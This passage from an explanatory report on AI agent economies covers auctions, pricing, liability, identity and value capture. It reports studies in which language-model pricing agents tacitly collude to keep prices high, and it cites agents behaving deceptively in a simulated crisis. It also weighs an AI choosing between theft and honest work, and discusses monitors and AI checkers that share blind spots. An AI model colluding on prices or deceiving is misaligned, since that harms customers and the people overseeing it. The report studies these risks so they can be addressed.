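Prices can also help a planner without a real market. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* describes WALRAS, Wellman's 1993 system for simulating a market. A designer lists the goods and creates agents that produce or consume them. The system then looks for an equilibrium, in which supply matches demand, and the planner can carry out the result.

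Auctions are too expensive for very small jobs. If an auction uses a cent's worth of computing, it adds 0.02% to the cost of a $50 job but 50% to the cost of a 2-cent job. *Markets and Computation* therefore predicts "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Halden, for example, could buy 1,000 agent-hours at auction each morning and have a manager assign them to jobs. This mixture is the most sensible default for a projection, since companies already rent cloud computers in a market and decide internally how to use them.

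### Could a central AI know enough?

The classic argument for prices is about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, one shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. A central board can't get such knowledge from statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter.

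In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users all over the world economize or switch to substitutes, most of them without knowing or needing to know what happened. The same would apply to chips. If a fire closes a memory plant and the rent for a chip rises from $4 to $6 an hour, Halden will postpone rereading its old policies without knowing about the fire.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI weakens both obstacles to central control. It can turn what people on the spot know into data that headquarters can copy, and process far more of that data than human managers could. Their early example is the bakery chain Mrs. Fields, whose headquarters in the 1980s used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples.

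Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns the assets of its N branches with one whose branch managers own them. Owners have a stronger incentive to learn local tastes, because they can keep some of the benefit if they part ways with headquarters. On the other hand, joint direction makes a manager's effort λ times as productive, though only at the K branches whose information headquarters can process. A manager working alone achieves a fraction α of what the same effort would add with headquarters' help. If headquarters can acquire the local knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

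λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches and α = 0.2, if headquarters can process only 10 branches, joint direction has to make effort 12 times as productive for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

But N also grows in a fast-growing economy. If AI lets headquarters process ten times as much while the number of branches or agents also grows tenfold, N/K stays the same and the threshold hardly moves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines add to the number of situations someone has to plan for. They also expect some decisions to stay local because signals take time to travel, rare cases are hard to learn from data, or the law requires a human to decide.

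AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters often has the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to market the product or manage suppliers. If AI gave a restaurant owner the same skills, the owner might not need the franchise.

The model also leaves out people who misreport what they know. If Halden's planner gives chips to the most urgent jobs, every department has a reason to call its jobs urgent, and a smarter planner can only partly correct for that. Central planning therefore requires knowledge that can be copied, honest reports and enough processing power to act before the facts change. Prices require competition among sellers and bids that reflect real needs. The conditions for planning are easier to meet inside one company than across an economy.

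### An auction for one hour of chips

Auctions can give bidders a reason to be honest. Suppose a data center offers three agents one hour on a rack of chips. A clinic's agent would use it to find patients who received a recalled drug, Halden's agent to update a storm forecast, and a game studio's agent to test a new level. The hour is worth $120 to the clinic, $80 to Halden and $50 to the studio. Each agent submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the hour is worth to them, the clinic wins, pays $80 and comes out $40 ahead.

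Halden's agent doesn't know the other bids. The table shows what it would gain by bidding $60, its true value of $80, or $100.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $60 | Gain from bidding $80 | Gain from bidding $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $70 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $90 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bidding $80 is never worse than bidding another amount, and is sometimes better. Halden's bid determines only whether it wins, because its rivals' bids set the price. A lower bid can lose an hour that would have been worth buying, and a higher one can make Halden pay more than the hour is worth. If winners paid their own bids, Halden would do best to guess the next-highest bid and bid just above it, which Drexler and Miller considered wasted effort.

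This reasoning assumes an honest seller and independent bidders. A seller who can see the bids could add a fake one of $119, and two bidders could agree that one of them will bid low. The reasoning also covers only a single hour. If Halden's forecast takes two hours in a row, one hour alone may be worthless, and no bid for it is obviously right.

Even with honest bids, the hour can go to the wrong job. Suppose the clinic has only $60 left in its budget. Halden now wins and pays $60. The patients need the hour as much as before, but it goes to a job worth $80 instead of one worth $120. A lender could solve this if finding the patients earned the clinic money, but finding them may not earn any. Wealth can also distort the result, as when a rich studio owner bids $150 just to spare a designer an hour of boredom.

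*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same budget in a special currency, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose each of the three users gets 100 credits for the week. The clinic bids 90 for the hour, Halden 50 and the studio 20. The clinic wins, pays the second-highest bid of 50 and has 50 credits left.

This outcome passes Dworkin's envy test, under which nobody should prefer another user's purchases and remaining money to their own. The clinic has the hour and 50 credits. Halden values the hour at 50 credits, so it would be no happier with the clinic's holdings than with its own 100 credits. The studio would prefer to keep what it has.

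Equal budgets don't remove every advantage. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of each hour, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part. Who counts as a user also matters, because a clinic with 5,000 patients probably shouldn't get the same budget as one person who plays games.

### Markets that someone designs and markets that just appear

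Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade. They classify these economies by origin (planned or spontaneous) and by permeability, meaning how easily events in the agents' markets affect the human economy and vice versa. A government trial with play money would be planned and almost impermeable. If companies let their agents trade through ordinary bank accounts, the market would be spontaneous and fully permeable, and in practice part of the human economy.

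They expect something close to the second case unless people act deliberately. No single company can prevent it, because permeability depends on what everyone does. A company that isolated its own agents would probably lose business to competitors that didn't.

A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation, but Tomašev and colleagues admit that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be useful. Suppose each company may convert credits worth at most $100,000 into dollars each week. If the credit market collapses, a panic can't drain more than that per company each week. But if Halden's agents earn credits worth $500,000 a week by selling storm forecasts, Halden can't use most of that income to pay salaries. Raising the limit would let Halden convert more each week, but it would also increase what each company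 could drain in a panic by the same amount.

Designers could also direct a market toward a public goal, an arrangement Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy. A city might pay credits for verified reductions in energy use, and agents would buy data, computing time and one another's services to earn them. The agents would choose the method, but somebody would still have to choose the goal and how to measure it. If the city measures only electricity, an agent could earn credits by switching buildings to gas heating. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small trials, such as the power grid of a university campus. Starting small seems wise, because governments' attempts to steer markets toward such missions have yet to succeed in many areas.

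### Sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to

Prices guide resources well only if sellers compete. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects that a price cut would start a price war. Agents running on language models readily collude this way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. They instructed "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period.

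| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with more data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
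| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some kinds of diversity therefore work much better than others. Sellers with different goals or information find it harder to keep prices up, but the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, though they were highest with three. Five sellers may not be enough to prevent collusion with other models or rules, since groups of up to eight colluded in Anthropic's tests.

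Agents can also push up prices by selling less, as the owners of scarce chips might. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Overpriced computing would put fewer agents to work, because customers would give up their least valuable tasks while chips sat idle.

How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, a market in which simpler learning programs usually end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved toward the competitive price when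 they faced copies of themselves. A regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

Checking the agents' messages may not reveal tacit collusion, because agents can collude without sending any. Better signs are prices that stay up when costs fall and prices that drop sharply as soon as a new seller arrives.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for collusion in a simulation with two sellers. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random worked best, pushing prices below the competitive level for such a market.

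Both stronger remedies would be harder to apply outside a simulation. To calculate damages, a regulator needs to know what the competitive price would have been. A seller that charges random prices may lose money, so someone would have to cover its losses. Hiding rivals' prices from sellers could also help, but customers use the same information to find the cheapest offer.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

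Buyers' errors can distort prices even when sellers compete. Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which agents' mistakes do not distort prices: each buyer is small compared with the market, and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model are likely to violate the second condition.

Suppose each agent's estimate of what an hour of computing is worth has a typical error of $10. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates has a typical error of $1. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of that average is $5.07, and using a million agents would only reduce it to $5.00. With that correlation, adding agents beyond a few dozen barely improves the accuracy of the price.

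The error is also $5 if four models each run a quarter of the agents, all copies of a model make the same error, and different models' errors are unrelated. With a single model, the error would be $10, and reducing it to $1 would take 100 models with unrelated errors. Even four such models may be hard to find, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

Diversity also has drawbacks. If the second-best model costs 20% more per task and does half of the work, the total cost rises by 10%. Different models also work together less easily than copies of one model. Diversity is therefore most worthwhile where a shared error would be very expensive, as in setting prices for a whole market or approving payments. A market operator could find out how much diversity it needs by giving the same unfamiliar case to agents from many owners and checking whether their wrong answers match.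 Adding random numbers to agents' instructions, which helped groups spread out over two resources, would not correct a false belief that all the agents share.

### Crashes, halts and limits

Agents that react the same way are most dangerous when they trade faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh think automated trading probably made the crash worse. The programs that normally buy when others sell could bear only limited risk, so they could not absorb the selling. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day.

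A market for computing time could crash in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 companies have bought chip-hours in advance, and their agents resell them whenever the price falls below $3. One large sale pushes the price to $2.90, so all the agents sell, and the price drops to $1. The damage could spread to the human economy if banks have lent money to data centers based on expected rents. Warning signs include fewer offers to buy, agents passing the same hours back and forth, and a price that falls without news about supply or demand.

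The usual remedy is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. In 2010 an automatic five-second halt in an important futures market gave buyers time to return, and its prices soon began to recover. But in January 2016 China's stock exchanges dropped a new circuit breaker after four trading days. It had ended trading early on two of them, and traders may have rushed to sell before the next halt. In a market for computing, a halt would also delay urgent jobs like the clinic's search for patients.

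A trading pause helps only if some traders change their decisions afterward. Five seconds is enough for an agent to reconsider, but a thousand copies of the same model may all decide to keep selling. A market dominated by one model would therefore need longer pauses, so that people or other models could step in.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose automated overseers that would watch every trade and freeze individual agents that malfunction, sending only the hardest cases to human experts. Even a small share of cases could keep many people busy. If agents make 100 million trades a day and one in 10,000 needs half an hour of human review, the work would take 625 full-time reviewers. The overseers should also run on a different model from the traders, or they may miss the same errors the traders miss.

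Transaction limits cap how much an agent can trade in a given time, which slows a crash from the start. They also block honest customers with sudden large needs, such as Halden after a storm. And they are easy to evade if they apply to each agent separately. For example, if the limit is $1,000 an hour, an owner who starts 10,000 copies can trade $10 million an hour. A limit per owner would prevent this, but only if the market can tell which agents belong to the same owner.

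## Giving agents identities, contracts and someone who answers for them

Knowing who owns an agent matters even more when a purchase goes wrong and somebody has to pay for the damage.

Suppose a storm hits a port where a tanker insured by Halden Marine is docked. Halden's agent pays $4,000 for satellite images of the port to an agent of Petrel, an invented mapping company. Petrel's agent sends images taken the day before the storm. They show an undamaged ship, so Halden's agent clears it to sail. The ship takes on water, and salvage costs $300,000.

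### Proving whom an agent acts for

Before two agents trade, each needs evidence that the other represents a company that can pay or deliver. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into three parts. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links an agent to them. Certification provides evidence of facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID collects this information for one running agent. The owner's name doesn't have to be public, but a court could look it up when there is a reason to, as with a license plate.

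If an agent logs in to its owner's account, the service can already trace its actions to that account, and banks already verify who their customers are. But many accounts identify their owner only by a pseudonym, and in 2025 Chan and colleagues knew of no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other. In October 2026 the companies Circle and Proof were still demonstrating how identity and payment protocols could work together, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026).

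Tomašev and colleagues propose digital certificates that agents could check instantly. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that Petrel's agent has completed 500 sales. Petrel's agent would store it, and Halden's agent could verify the signature. Halden can rely on the certificate only as far as it trusts the marketplace, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that Petrel's agent will complete the next sale.

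A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and Hadfield and Koh point out that both sides need to know they can go to court before they sign a contract. No such registration system exists for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for several levels of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its data access, its degree of autonomy and the company responsible for it, and would offer legal protections to encourage registration.

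The European Union requires registration only for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 or later. Tomašev and colleagues mention that lawmakers could also forbid deals with unregistered agents. That would strongly push owners to register, but it would also shut out honest owners who hadn't yet registered.

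Investigators may be able to trace some agents without a register. In the method of *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), an authority plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that runs the model then searches its records for the session that contains the canary. A simple phrase worked almost perfectly when owners did not try to evade detection. To counter owners who filter or paraphrase what their agents read, the researchers tied the canaries to the meaning of the text, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method depends on the cooperation of the company that runs the model, so it would not help if Petrel ran an open model on its own chips.

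Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies basic questions, such as how they might identify agents on their own systems. By October it had published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. However, the identity project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The project could therefore help Halden manage its own 300 agents before it helps Halden decide whether to trust Petrel's agents.

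### Limiting what the agent may do

Halden wants its agent to buy images but not a satellite, and several payment systems already let owners set such limits in advance. One is the Machine Payments Protocol, built by the payment company Stripe with Tempo. According to the data company Dune, an agent using it can authorize a maximum amount once and then make many small payments. Google's AP2 is a framework for verifying that a user authorized a purchase.

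A spending limit caps the price of a bad purchase, but not the damage it can do. Halden's agent stayed within a $5,000 limit and still caused a loss of $300,000. It would have helped to limit the agent's actions, letting it buy images but requiring a person to clear a ship to sail. Chan and colleagues call systems that let people step in this way "oversight layers". They are among the easiest parts of the infrastructure to introduce, because they help Halden even if no other company has them. Nvidia began offering controls on agents' identity, authority and access in September 2026 (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

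Limits are harder to enforce when agents delegate. If Halden's agent asks a second agent to find the images and the second asks a third, Petrel may not be able to tell whether Halden authorized the last request. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* notes that common login standards can handle one party acting for another, but that authority and accountability can fragment in longer chains of delegation. As with trading limits, any helpers an agent starts should share its $5,000 budget instead of each getting its own.

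Many of these rules exist only in a prompt. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) calls this problem "rule debt". An employee might tell an agent to use only images taken after the storm, but nobody owns that instruction, tests it or compares it with company policy. When the employee leaves or the company changes models, the rule may disappear without anyone noticing.

### Agreeing and paying

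The two agents need a common way to exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to one another. Companies haven't settled on one set of standards. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were still working on shared protocols in November 2026.

A protocol can deliver an offer and an acceptance without settling whether they bind anyone. Proof that Halden's agent acts for Halden would give a court evidence of a contract. The agents could also use escrow, in which a third party holds the $4,000 until Petrel delivers. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) describes an emerging standard for escrow between agents. Software can easily confirm that a file has arrived, but it would have caught Petrel's mistake only if payment had depended on the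 date of the images.

The payment protocol with the most published data is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a file or service, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorization. An intermediary checks the signature and transfers the money on a blockchain, usually in a currency tied to the dollar. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that over 87% of payments on the blockchain Base were for less than 10 cents. Card fees can exceed the price of purchases this small.

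Agents use x402 much less than the number of payments suggests. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth $52.7 million since May 2025, an average of 26 cents. Excluding payments to oneself, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million, about half the value. Of that, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents rather than ordinary scripts, or $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. The test used to distinguish agents from scripts may miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly.

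Other counts differ widely. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted total at $15.0 million, while OpenZeppelin cites $24 million for a single 30-day period. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) confirmed only $639,049 in payments on Base, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, or about five sellers for every buyer.

The trend depends on the measure too. The running total on Base passed 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026, but Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reports that x402's volume fell 93% that year. A running total can keep rising while use collapses. These figures show that markets in which agents pay one another are still tiny, but not that few agents are working, because companies mostly pay for agents through subscriptions and invoices.

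### Keeping records and complaining

After the tanker takes on water, Halden needs to show what its agent ordered and what Petrel's agent sent. An x402 payment leaves a public record of two addresses and an amount. The record doesn't include the owners' names unless they volunteer them, and Hodge found that most don't. Halden would have to rely on its own logs and Petrel's.

Chan and colleagues propose shared systems for reporting incidents and for rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A rollback could return the $4,000 and, if the ship were still in port, cancel the order to sail, but it couldn't refloat a ship.

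Records also let future customers avoid a bad seller, but Hadfield and Koh warn that more record-keeping isn't always better. A permanent blacklist would punish an accidental breach forever, and customers may mostly choose a few agents with long, favorable histories. Agents may also find ways to erase or falsify their records. Because agents can be copied, Petrel could delete the one that made the mistake and start an identical one with a clean history. A bad record should therefore apply to the owner and the model as well as the agent.

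### Who pays for the damage

In late 2026 agents are not legal entities, so Halden's practical option is to complain to Petrel or sue it in an ordinary court. Lawmakers could assign liability to the company that deployed the agent, the developer of its model, or the agent itself.

The case for holding Petrel liable is that it chose the task, profits from the sale and can check the result. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule under which every agent that signs contracts has a registered person or company who answers for everything it does. They explain that this would break with existing law, because few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid, and employers generally answer only for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority. If Petrel told its agent to "increase sales", it isn't clear whether sending old images was within that authority.

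The developer is better placed to fix a flaw in the model, since one correction protects every customer. But it may know nothing about Petrel's instructions or data. Its losses could also be large, because copies share flaws. If the same error caused $300,000 of damage at each of 10,000 customers, the bill would be $3 billion. Fear of such bills could lead developers to test their models better or to keep useful ones off the market.

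If the agent itself is liable, the victim can collect only what the agent owns, and this limit affects how the agent behaves. Suppose Petrel sells 100,000 sets of images a year and one of them causes a $300,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $3 a sale. Checking the date of every image would prevent the loss and cost $1 a sale.

| Who bears the loss | Expected cost to Petrel of not checking, per sale | Does Petrel save money by checking? |
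|---|---|---|
| Petrel | $3.00 | Yes |
| The developer | Nothing | No, unless the developer requires checks |
| An agent that owns $10,000 | $0.10 | No |
| An agent insured for the full loss | About $3.00 in premiums | Yes, if the insurer charges less for checked images |

The best default is probably for the deployer to pay anyone the agent harms, and then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. That way, the victim doesn't have to work out which part of a complicated system failed. Regulators could also act before anything goes wrong. Hadfield and Koh suggest something like occupational licensing, with special training and testing for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure.

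Insurance could cover losses too large for Petrel to pay, but shared flaws are also a problem for insurers. An insurer that covers 10,000 independent businesses can expect a fairly steady number of claims each year. If all 10,000 run the same model, it may have almost no claims for years and then thousands in a week. It would have to hold large reserves, limit how many customers use one model, or exclude such events from its policies.

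Some responsibility is also hard to transfer by contract. Hydari and Muzaffar theorize that a buyer can hand over work freely when the result is easy to check and the supplier can take responsibility for it. A signed audit doesn't qualify because the supplier can't take responsibility for it.

### The case for limited legal standing

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein made the best-known case for giving AI systems some legal rights. They wanted to keep people safe from future AI with goals of its own. If such a system can't own anything or enforce a promise, people can take whatever it earns, so it has little to gain from cooperating. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would let it profit from peaceful trade.

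Suppose an agent could either steal $1,000 from Halden once, after which nobody would deal with it, or earn $100 a month by honest work. Theft looks better if Halden can refuse to pay the wages, but if a court will enforce payment, honest work brings in more after ten months. This holds only if the agent cares about future income and can't take so much at once that it no longer needs to trade.

Corporations are legal fictions with no human body, but they can own property and appear in court. Hadfield and Koh treat similar legal standing as an option for agents, provided that the agents control assets of their own that a court can seize.

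Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay a court's award. An agent with $10,000 could pay only 3% of the salvage bill, and its owner could keep it from having more by withdrawing its profits each night. Petrel could also give each risky job to a separate agent with almost no assets. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring insurance and keeping the owner liable for whatever the agent can't pay. Under those rules, an agent's legal standing would give people it harms a source of compensation in addition to the owner.

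Liability is harder to assign when agents can be copied. Suppose Petrel has started five copies of its agent, with the same memories, by the time Halden wins in court. If only the original owes the money, Petrel can move its business to the copies, but if all six owe it, a single mistake could ruin agents that took no part in the sale.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose that the law recognize a new kind of company that people own and AI systems run. The company would sign contracts and pay damages from its own assets, so a court wouldn't need to decide which copy of an AI did what. Its AI managers would also have a reason to admit only agents that share their goals, since others could waste the company's money. This last claim is speculative, because it assumes that AI managers can recognize one another's goals and care about the company's assets. The simpler part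 of the proposal, a registered company with assets and human owners, doesn't depend on those assumptions.

### When checking costs more than doing

The cheapest way to handle a dispute is to prevent it by catching the mistake first, but people can check only so much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time. The paper notes that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat and short pieces of code, produced results that people can check in seconds. A month-long project is much harder to check.

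If agents produce 100 times as much and people can check twice as much, the checked share falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Suppose Halden's agents write 1,000 damage reports a day, 4% of them are wrong, and people check half of all the reports. A correct report is worth $100. A wrong one is worth nothing if someone catches the error and costs $3,000 if no one does.

| | At the start | 100 times the output | 100 times the output, half the error rate |
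|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a day | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports people check | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share checked | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that slip through | 20 | 3,960 | 1,980 |
| Daily value after losses | $36,000 | −$2.28 million | $3.86 million |

In the middle column, sales at $100 a report would be about 100 times their starting level, but the company's work would do more harm than good. Catalini and colleagues call an economy in this state a "Hollow Economy". Companies have a reason to let this happen when customers or the public bear most of the losses. Output statistics could miss the damage for years, so a projection that counts everything agents produce as growth would be too high.

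The last column shows the argument's main weakness. The checked share falls by a factor of 50, but the share of all reports with an undetected error only doubles, from 2% to 4%. Halving the agents' error rate would undo that increase. The danger is therefore greatest where mistakes are very damaging or where accuracy improves more slowly than output grows.

People can also learn a lot from a small sample. If they check 1,000 reports at random and find 40 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 5%, whether the total is 10,000 or ten million. An insurer could use that estimate to set a premium. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. If an error affects one report in 100,000, people checking 1,000 reports a day would find it about once every 100 days.

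Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that automates their jobs will have fewer experts later. Senior staff who write down what they know help train their replacements. These predictions come from a model, not measurements, and better tools could let each expert check work much faster.

In a related model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarize, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't tell good machines from ones that mainly copy themselves, the copying kind takes over and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme case, but it shows how an economy could be very busy and produce nothing people want.

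### Letting AI check AI

Other agents could do the checking. Suppose an AI checker reviews the 3,960 errors that Halden's staff missed and catches 90% of those it can recognize. If it can recognize all of them, 396 remain. A second checker that also catches 90%, and whose misses are independent of the first's, would reduce that to about 40.

Now suppose half of the errors come from a blind spot that the checkers share with the agents that wrote the reports. The first checker leaves 2,178 errors and the second leaves 2,000. A hundred more checkers of the same kind would still leave 1,980, but Halden's managers might feel safer with each one. Catalini and colleagues warn about this false confidence.

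AI checking works best when the answer doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A program can compare an image's date with the date of the storm, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. For other work, the checker should run on a different model from the agent it checks and have access to different data, as should a market's automated overseers. People can then review the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

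### Separating rule-making, execution and judgment

Ruan proposes to build such checks into every job. In most systems a single agent can plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result, which Ruan calls a "Logic Monopoly". The proposal divides these powers as a constitution does. In Halden's purchase, one agent would write the rule that images must date from after the storm, a second would buy them, and a third would check them before the payment went through or the ship sailed. Hardware and a blockchain would enforce the separation and keep a record that no agent could alter. Agents would also deposit money that they would lose if they broke the rules.

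Ruan cites one set of security tests in which a combination of attacks succeeded 84% of the time across ten scenarios. He also cites a simulated economy in which 31% of agents behaved deceptively during crises and accumulated wealth much faster than honest agents. These results show that agents need some kind of check, but not that dividing powers works. Ruan illustrates that remedy with a design for settling payments across borders but doesn't report a trial of it. He also has an interest in the proposed system's adoption, because he works for a foundation whose digital token is part of it.

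The earlier experiments on teams of Claude agents give Ruan's proposal mixed support. In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote the safety rules before work began, as Ruan's rule-maker would. But one programmer then took responsibility for the whole system. Dividing a job among three agents could lead each to assume that another will catch mistakes.

A direct test would give the same tasks and computing budget to single agents, to teams with divided powers, and to teams in which one agent is responsible for the whole. Researchers could plant errors, such as an outdated image, and count how many each arrangement catches. They should run the test once with copies of one model and once with models from different developers, because a judge that misses the same errors as the buyer is not an independent check.

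## Deciding who owns the agents and receives the income

Owners pay for their agents' mistakes and also collect the income from their work. Suppose the agents that businesses use in one city do work worth $10 million a year and need $2 million of computing. If only one developer has a model that can do the work, it can charge close to $10 million, and most of the $8 million difference goes to its shareholders. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the price toward $2 million, and the businesses keep the difference or pass it on to their customers. If the city owns the only developer, residents get the $8 million. The agents and their output are the same in all three cases, so a growth projection alone can't show who would be better off.

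### Where one dollar goes

Halden Marine, the invented ship insurer, pays a developer $1 for agent work. The developer rents chips from a data center, which bought them from Nvidia, which paid other companies for processors and memory. How much of the dollar each company keeps depends on its gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold.

In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, and that Nvidia's margin on its systems is around 75%. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such estimates to investors. If data centers spend two thirds of their revenue on Nvidia systems, which is only a guess, Halden's dollar divides as follows.

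| Who keeps it | Developer's margin is 38% | Developer's margin is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before training and other costs | 38 cents | 70 cents |
| Data center, for power, buildings, interest and profit | 21 cents | 10 cents |
| Nvidia, before research and other costs | 31 cents | 15 cents |
| Nvidia's suppliers | 10 cents | 5 cents |

Nvidia's share halves even though it doesn't cut its prices. The developer earns more from each chip, so the chip's rent is a smaller share of the developer's revenue.

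Most of the developer's 70 cents is not profit, because the developer also has to pay for training the next model. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's overall gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, before the company published its accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported a projected operating profit of $559 million for that quarter, or about 5 cents per dollar of revenue.

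Contracts also affect who receives the income, so two identical agents can earn money for different companies. Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models keep a share of the price, which Anthropic counts as both revenue and a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

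Profit tends to go to the stage of the supply chain that buyers can't replace and competitors can't quickly expand. In 2024 Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Tunguz, while chip and power suppliers did very well. When memory then ran short, its price rose sixfold in a year, and the memory maker SK hynix reported an operating margin of 76%, according to Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026). By May 2026 the best models were scarce too, and Nishball and colleagues thought the models' developers were capturing most of the new value.

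They also thought Nvidia could charge more. If it doubled its prices and data centers passed on the increase, Halden would still pay $1, but another 20 cents of it would go to hardware, leaving the developer with 50 cents.

The savings from using agents may exceed the payment for their work. If $1 of agent work replaces $20 of staff time, Halden saves $19. It keeps most of that if it has few competitors. If every insurer uses agents, premiums fall and most of the savings go to shipowners. In both cases, the employees whose work is replaced lose income unless they find other work or own shares in one of the companies.

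### Who holds the computing power

Most of the companies that own AI chips don't develop the best-known models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips take to enter service. If it takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. Epoch AI later published estimates for five developers.

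| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
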